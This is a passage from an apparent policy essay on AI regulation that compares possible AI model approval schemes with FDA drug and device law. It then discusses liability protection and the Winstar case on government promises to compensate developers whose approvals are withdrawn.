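The company could still defeat the purpose of such a plan by retesting until an update passes. If an inadequate update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is about 64%. A good plan must therefore limit how often the company can retest and require new photographs for each retest.

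Section 515C also guards against gradual decline. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. The new device must be compared with the version of the older device that the FDA originally authorised, not with a version its maker later changed under a plan. A device with such a plan must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't get a poor product approved by promising to improve it.

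If an update fails its criteria and the company releases it anyway, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop sales. Under the plan, the FDA gives up its right to review each listed change, and the company accepts a test whose result it can't dispute afterwards. But section 515C doesn't stop the FDA from acting against a device that turns out to be dangerous.

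### Change plans for general-purpose models

Frontier developers also update their models often, so a similar plan would spare them repeated reviews. It would work best for narrow changes, such as the new classifier that Anthropic trained after the June 2026 suspension. An approved plan could have set a minimum for attacks blocked and a maximum for harmless requests refused, and let Anthropic release any classifier that met both limits.

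Retraining the model itself is harder to plan for. A skin-cancer program has one purpose, known users and a correct answer for each photograph, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses. Better performance makes most medical devices safer, so a plan can set minimum scores for them. But training a general-purpose model to write better software may also make it better at attacking computers. For a frontier model, a regulator would therefore also need maximum scores for dangerous abilities, and tests that could detect abilities nobody had expected.

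A plan could allow modest retraining if the developer stayed below a fixed amount of computation, repeated all the safety tests and stopped if any dangerous ability increased by more than a set amount. A much more capable successor would need its own approval. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about drug-style approval for AI would apply fully to that successor, but less to a small change in a model the regulator already knew well. Such a plan would not suit models with published weights, because anyone can modify them.

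### Taking an approval away

In American law, the burden of proof for withdrawing a drug's approval depends on whether there is new evidence. The FDA must find that the drug is unsafe if it has only the evidence it had at the time of approval, but if there is new evidence, or a new way of testing, it need only find that the drug is no longer shown to be safe. The FDA must also withdraw approval if new information leaves too little evidence that the drug works, or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact.

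This is a sensible way to limit regulators' changes of mind. A new official can't withdraw a drug merely by interpreting the old data more cautiously, but the company has to defend the drug again when new evidence emerges. An AI law could make the same distinction. If someone discovered a new jailbreak, the developer would have to show that its model was still safe enough. Without new evidence, the regulator would have to prove that the model was dangerous.

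The company normally gets notice and a hearing before withdrawal. If the drug is an "imminent hazard to the public health", the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. The Secretary can't delegate this decision, so a senior politician is answerable for it. Secretaries have very rarely used the power; the best-known case is the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977.

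The company has 60 days to challenge a withdrawal in a federal appeals court, and the drug normally stays off the market during the appeal. The court must accept the Secretary's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The statute provides no compensation.

Ordinary withdrawal can be slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, through an accelerated route that required a further trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until April 2023, after the manufacturer contested the withdrawal. Procedures that protect a company from a hasty reversal can also keep an ineffective drug on sale. More often, companies withdraw drugs themselves. Merck stopped selling the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

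The FDA can ban a medical device if it poses an unreasonable and substantial risk, and can make the ban effective immediately if the danger is serious enough. In 2020 it banned devices that give people electric shocks to stop them from injuring themselves. A federal appeals court overturned the ban the following year because the statute did not allow the FDA to prohibit one use of a device while leaving others legal. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to ban individual uses, so manufacturers could no longer rely on the old limit in court.

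### Approval as a defence in court

Vioxx's approval did not prevent patients from suing Merck. Two Supreme Court cases a year apart established that whether approval protects a manufacturer from such lawsuits depends largely on whether the product is a drug or a device.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. His doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure stated on the label. Riegel and his wife sued under New York law, arguing that Medtronic had designed and labelled the catheter badly. The US Supreme Court ruled against them, 8–1. A 1976 federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Court held that a jury's verdict can amount to such a requirement. The FDA had approved this catheter's design and label in detail, and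 Medtronic needed its permission to change them in ways that affected safety.

This protection has limits. A patient can still sue a manufacturer for breaking the FDA's requirements if state law provides a matching claim. The protection also generally doesn't cover devices that the FDA cleared only because they were substantially equivalent to older ones. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full approval and 20 on a clearance. Manufacturers therefore get the stronger protection only after the more thorough review. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to take away injured patients' right to sue.

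In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), by contrast, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the FDA's approval of a drug label did not protect Wyeth from liability. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected the nausea drug Phenergan in a way that let it enter an artery. The FDA-approved label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. A Vermont jury found the warning inadequate, and the Court upheld an award of more than $6 million. Congress had passed no law for drugs like the one for devices, and FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen its warning without waiting for approval. Wyeth could have avoided liability with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, but it had none.

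The majority thought lawsuits helped uncover dangers that the FDA, with some 11,000 drugs to monitor, might miss. Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that juries see only the injured patient, while the FDA also has to consider everyone the drug helps. Both arguments are reasonable, but the majority's rule gives a manufacturer a reason to act on evidence of harm that emerges after approval. The Court followed the same logic in 2011, when it protected makers of generic drugs from claims over inadequate warnings because they could not change their labels on their own.

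By that reasoning, approval should give AI developers little protection if they run their models on their own servers and are free to add safeguards at any time. A developer that learned of a new danger and did nothing could hardly blame the regulator. The case for protection would be stronger if the regulator had thoroughly reviewed a particular safeguard and forbidden the developer to alter it. A predetermined change control plan would fall in between, because the developer could make some improvements without permission but not others. The state safe harbours for AI give a developer's certificate or audit the same weight regardless of what the developer was free to change. A law could instead limit protection to the parts of the model that the developer was not allowed to change.

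## The Winstar case and broken regulatory promises

When the US Food and Drug Administration rescinded its agreement with Amarin, the company received no compensation. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), by contrast, seven of the nine US Supreme Court justices held the government liable for breach of contract after Congress overrode promises that banking regulators had made to some savings banks. The justices did so even though the banks accepted that Congress could change the rules.

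### Paying with accounting rules

Savings banks take deposits and lend the money to people buying houses. When interest rates rose in the late 1970s, many savings banks had to pay depositors more than they earned on old fixed-rate mortgages, and about 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. The federal insurer of their deposits could not afford to close all the insolvent ones. In 1985 it had $4.55 billion, and its parent agency, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, estimated that closing them would cost $15.8 billion.

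The regulators therefore encouraged healthy banks and outside investors to take over failing savings banks. They had little cash to offer, so they offered favourable accounting. When a company buys a business for more than its identifiable assets are worth, accountants record the difference as an asset called goodwill, which normally reflects things like loyal customers. The buyer of a failing savings bank took on debts larger than the bank's assets, and the regulators let it record the shortfall as "supervisory goodwill". They also let it count this goodwill towards the capital that every savings bank had to hold to absorb losses.

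In 1981 Glendale, a profitable savings bank with a net worth of $277 million, took over a Florida savings bank whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. The regulators agreed that Glendale could count this shortfall as an asset, called goodwill, and write it off over 40 years. Without the goodwill, Glendale would have been insolvent by about $460 million from the day of the merger. Investors formed Winstar to buy a failing savings bank in Minnesota, and the regulators gave it 35 years to write off its goodwill. Statesman took over four savings banks in Florida and Iowa and was given 25 years. It could also count $26 million of the deposit insurer's contribution as permanent capital.

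The long periods made the merged banks look more profitable than they were. Suppose a bank acquired $700 million of goodwill, along with mortgages worth $700 million less than borrowers would eventually repay. It could book the gain on the mortgages over about seven years, or $100 million a year, while writing off the goodwill over 40 years, or only $17.5 million a year. It would report an extra profit of $82.5 million a year for seven years, then losses for 33 years as it wrote off the remaining goodwill.

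In 1989 Congress concluded that such accounting had hidden the industry's weakness and made the crisis worse. It required savings banks to hold capital of at least 3% of their assets and phased out supervisory goodwill by 1995. More than 500 banks reported failing at least one of the new capital tests. Regulators seized the banks owned by Winstar and Statesman. Glendale survived by raising a large amount of private capital, and all three companies sued.

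### Whether there was a contract

The government argued that the merger documents had only described the policy at the time. The courts disagreed, because the agreements incorporated the regulators' resolutions and letters about goodwill. Justice David Souter, who wrote the main opinion, added that it would have been "madness" for the buyers to rely on a policy that the regulators could change at will. The capital rules had changed three times in 1982 alone.

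The wording of such an agreement can decide the case. In an earlier case, another savings bank lost because its contract expressly let the government change the capital rules without being responsible for the consequences.

### Promising to pay if the law changes

Souter distinguished between promising that the law will stay the same and promising to pay if it changes. He borrowed the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's example of someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow. That person cannot make it rain, but can agree to bear the loss if it doesn't. Similarly, the regulators could not stop Congress from changing the capital rules, but they could agree that the government would bear the cost if Congress did. A later ruling in a similar case, *Citigroup, Inc. v. USA*, describes the regulators' promises as financial guarantees that left the government free to change its regulations.

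The government raised two main defences. One was the unmistakability doctrine, under which courts read a contract as giving up a government power only if its terms do so unmistakably. In 1908, for instance, the Supreme Court let St. Louis impose a new tax on streetcar companies that were already paying an agreed yearly fee, because the city had never clearly given up its power to tax them further.

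Souter and three other justices thought this doctrine applied only if enforcing the contract would block the use of a government power. Refunding a tax would block the power to tax, because it has the same effect as an exemption. But Glendale would still have to meet the new capital rules if it received damages.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two others, found this distinction artificial, since nearly every contract amounts to a promise to pay if one does not perform. He thought the doctrine did apply but that the regulators' promise was clear enough to satisfy it, because a promise to treat goodwill favourably only for as long as the government chose would have promised nothing.

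The other defence was the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government is generally not liable for breaking a contract if a law it passes for everyone happens to prevent it from performing. In a 1925 case, a man had bought silk from the army, but the government's railway administration stopped freight shipments of silk, and the price fell before his silk arrived. The Supreme Court denied him damages because the embargo was a general measure.

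Souter and two of his colleagues refused to apply this defence to a law that substantially released the government from its own contracts. Members of Congress had debated at length whether the 1989 law would break the goodwill agreements. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor did not join that part of the opinion, but she agreed with the three that the defence also failed for another reason. It excuses a party only when something happens that the parties had assumed would not, and the government's lawyer had conceded that they foresaw changes in the capital rules.

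Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, joined in most of his opinion by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. He thought lawyers could evade the unmistakability doctrine by asking for damages, and that judges could not tell whether an award of damages amounted to an exemption until they had calculated it. He also thought a 372-page law reorganising the supervision of a whole industry was general by any ordinary standard. He wanted strict rules because many officials can sign contracts, and taxpayers pay for their mistakes.

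No opinion had five justices' support for all of its reasoning. A future developer could be fairly confident that the government can make an enforceable promise to pay, but less confident about how clearly the contract must state that promise.

### What the banks recovered

According to the Justice Department, banks and investors brought 122 cases seeking $30 billion. FindLaw's *The Continuing Cost of the S&L Crisis* (2001) reported that some of the banks' lawyers expected the total cost to reach $30–50 billion. Glendale first won more than $908 million, but an appeals court set that award aside in 2001. Glendale eventually received nearly $381 million for losses it had suffered by relying on the agreement, and nothing for the lost goodwill. Several other plaintiffs recovered nothing.

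The cases were also slow. Anchor Savings Bank had been forced to sell valuable assets cheaply. In 2015, 26 years after Congress changed the law, a court added $63.2 million to the bank's award, bringing the total to $419.6 million, according to Jones Day's *Anchor obtains additional damages stemming from savings and loan crisis of 1980's* (2015). A start-up whose only AI model had lost its approval would probably not survive such a wait.

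Where regulators had seized a bank, much of any award would have gone back to the government. In one case the Treasury was owed 99% of the failed bank's deficit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand*.

Officials who break a promise often do not pay for it out of their own budgets. The Justice Department's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* (1998) concluded that the money for the Winstar cases should come from the fund that had taken over the old deposit insurer's obligations. Congress later provided an open-ended appropriation instead, according to the FDIC's *Executive Management Report*. Many other judgments against the United States are paid from the Judgment Fund, without a new vote in Congress. The fund paid out about $60 billion between 2008 and 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment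 Fund Fact Sheet* (2026).

Such a fund makes a promise of payment more credible, because Congress does not have to approve each payment. But it gives an agency little financial reason to keep the underlying promise. The Department of Energy contracted to start taking spent fuel from nuclear power plants in 1998 but did not. The Justice Department counted 72 claims from the plants' owners. The government has since paid them more than $10 billion and still has no permanent place for the fuel.

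### Informal assurances

Someone who relies on an official's word without a contract has much less protection. In *OPM v. Richmond*, a 1990 U.S. Supreme Court case, Charles Richmond had asked a federal employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The employee gave him outdated information, so Richmond earned too much and lost six months of payments. He invoked estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has acted on.

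The Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows the government to spend money only as a statute authorises. Otherwise, any official could commit public money by giving bad advice. The Court noted that it had never upheld an estoppel claim against the government for money, but that Congress could allow such claims by statute. It did not rule out estoppel in other kinds of case. Under this rule, an AI developer that relied on a reassuring email from a regulator could not expect compensation.

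British courts have long refused to let the government contract away its freedom to act in the public interest. During the First World War, British officials assured a Swedish shipping company that its ship, the Amphitrite, could leave if it landed a cargo at a British port, but then refused to let it go. According to I-CONnect's *Fetters on prerogative powers*, a judge rejected the company's claim in 1921, holding that the government could bind itself by a commercial contract but could not "fetter its future executive action".

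A later doctrine, legitimate expectation, gives some assurances legal force without a contract. Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, moved into a specialised home after her health authority promised that she could live there as long as she chose. The authority later decided to close the home. In 1999 the Court of Appeal held, in a judgment reported in 2001, that breaking the promise would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. The authority had made a clear promise to a few people, and keeping it would mainly cost money.

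A British regulator's written promise to one AI developer would be clear and specific, like the promise to Coughlan. But keeping it might endanger the public, which a court would weigh much more heavily than expense. The doctrine of legitimate expectation also does not stop Parliament from changing the law.

The European Court of Justice has protected people whom the authorities encouraged to act and then penalised for doing so. Mulder, a Dutch farmer, had accepted payment under a European scheme to stop selling milk for five years. When he wanted to start again in 1984, new rules based milk quotas on recent production, so he could not get a quota. In 1988 the court ruled that this violated his legitimate expectations, and in 1992 it held the European Community liable for losses caused by his complete exclusion. A developer that had only hoped for stable rules would have a much weaker case,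 since European courts generally expect businesses to anticipate changes in policy.

### A three-year promise to an AI developer

No court has applied these doctrines to the approval of an AI model, but an invented example shows how they might work. A new American AI agency approves a model and promises the approval will last three years. The developer has spent $180 million on the required tests and safeguards. After 14 months, the government decides to take the model out of use. The developer's options depend largely on the form of the promise.

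| Form of the promise | Who can undo it? | How fast? | What does it cost the government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | The agency | Within days | An explanation, and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Regulation | The agency, by issuing another regulation, or Congress | Often a year or more, but faster in an emergency | The work of making a new rule; normally no compensation |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto | Days in a crisis, but often years | Political effort; normally no compensation |
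| Contract with compensation | The agency or Congress can stop the model, but must pay | As fast as the law allows the model to be stopped | The agreed payment or the developer's proven losses |

A policy statement offers the least protection, although an agency can't always ignore people's reliance on it. In 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the government's decision to end a programme for young immigrants, partly because officials had not properly considered how people depended on it. The government could still try again to end the programme if it gave better reasons.

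A regulation takes longer to change, but the agency can still rewrite it, as the nuclear regulator did when it added grounds for reopening approved reactor designs. A statute protects the developer from the agency, but Congress can change it. The president signed the 1989 law that ended supervisory goodwill only about six months after proposing it.

The developer could also argue that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation under the Constitution. Courts seldom accept this argument when the government restricts a dangerous product.

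A contract would leave the government free to stop the model but make it pay for breaking its promise. Because the contract would be with the United States, the developer might be owed money whichever federal body stopped the model. That would help with a problem exposed by the June 2026 suspension, when the Commerce Department acted under its export powers. In *Winstar*, Congress broke a promise that regulators had made. The sovereign acts doctrine would be a weaker defence for an order aimed at one developer than for a law covering the whole industry.

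An ordinary approval would probably not count as such a contract. The savings banks had taken on debts that the government would otherwise have had to cover, whereas a developer that applies for permission gives the government nothing comparable. To form a contract, the developer would have to offer something in exchange, such as computing power for government researchers or safeguards that the law did not require.

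The agency would also need Congress's permission, because federal officials generally cannot promise open-ended payments without it. The deposit insurer had statutory authority to make contracts and to guarantee buyers against losses from taking over failing banks. An AI law would have to give its regulator similar authority and should limit the total payout.

The contract should state plainly that the government will pay even if Congress changes the law for safety reasons. Scalia noted that the Supreme Court had once suggested that some especially important government powers might override even a promise to pay. He did not think rules about commercial risk qualified. A ban intended to prevent mass deaths would be a harder case, which *Winstar* did not settle.

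A fixed payment would avoid decades of argument over losses. In the example, the contract could spread the $180 million evenly over 36 months, and the government would owe $5 million for each month remaining. If it withdrew the approval after 14 months, it would pay $110 million. This would cover the unrecovered cost of getting approval but not lost profits, so the developer would still bear part of the risk. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, partial compensation can be enough to encourage investment.

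### Binding later governments

Voters may elect a new government to stop a technology that the old one approved. If the old government has signed contracts worth billions of dollars, the new one may be unable to afford to stop it. The English jurist William Blackstone argued in 1765 that no parliament can bind later parliaments, since each has the same authority. On this view, officials should not be able to protect a policy from the next election by making it expensive to reverse.

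American law has never fully accepted Blackstone's argument. In 1810 Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that a legislature can repeal its predecessor's laws, but held that Georgia could not take back land that an earlier legislature had granted. Governments also bind their successors whenever they borrow money. If governments could cancel their debts at will, lenders would charge them more or refuse to lend. Souter made a similar argument about contracts and added that the ability to make binding promises is one of a government's powers.

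Requiring compensation also leaves a later government much freer than a promise never to act would. The new government can still ban the model on its first day in office, but it has to pay. Souter conceded that having to pay might deter regulation the public needs, but replied that every regulation has costs, and that Congress had accepted these when it authorised the guarantees. He also thought it unfair to make a few companies bear costs that the government had agreed to bear on behalf of the public.

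The history of the savings banks gives some support to Souter's reply. Congress passed the 1989 reform even though several members warned that it would break the government's agreements, and it rejected amendments that would have protected the affected banks. This is only weak evidence that compensation would not deter a future government, because many members may have expected that the government would never have to pay.

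A promise to pay can also hide the cost of a policy from voters. The banking regulators used goodwill because they lacked the cash to deal with failing banks, and the full cost emerged only after most of the officials had left. An AI regulator could likewise please both developers and the public by making generous promises that a later government would have to honour. If Congress had to set money aside when the regulator signed each contract, voters could see the cost much earlier.

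### Paying companies to stop something dangerous

Many people would object to paying a company because its product had turned out to threaten the public. Compensation would also make developers less careful. A developer with a failing model might seek the model's withdrawal to collect it, and a regulator worried about the cost might leave a harmful model in use for too long.

The terms of the contract could reduce these problems. The government would pay nothing if the developer had hidden evidence, broken the conditions of its approval or failed to make required repairs. A developer that promptly reported a new danger would keep its right to payment. Because the payment would cover only part of the developer's losses, most developers would still prefer to keep a successful model on the market. The regulator could suspend the model first and decide on payment later.

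These conditions would sometimes be hard to apply. If a developer did not know about a danger but could have found it with better tests, the two sides would argue about how much testing was reasonable. Adding exclusions would protect taxpayers from paying for developers' carelessness, but it would also give developers less certainty, and a broad list might make the promise nearly worthless.

The government could also make AI developers fund the compensation through a levy, much as banks pay for deposit insurance. Taxpayers would then not subsidise the industry's failures, and companies would have a reason to object if the regulator approved a competitor's dangerous model. But careful developers would help pay for careless ones unless the levy reflected each model's risk, which is very hard to estimate. A few large withdrawals could also exhaust the fund, as failures among savings banks exhausted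 their insurer in the 1980s.
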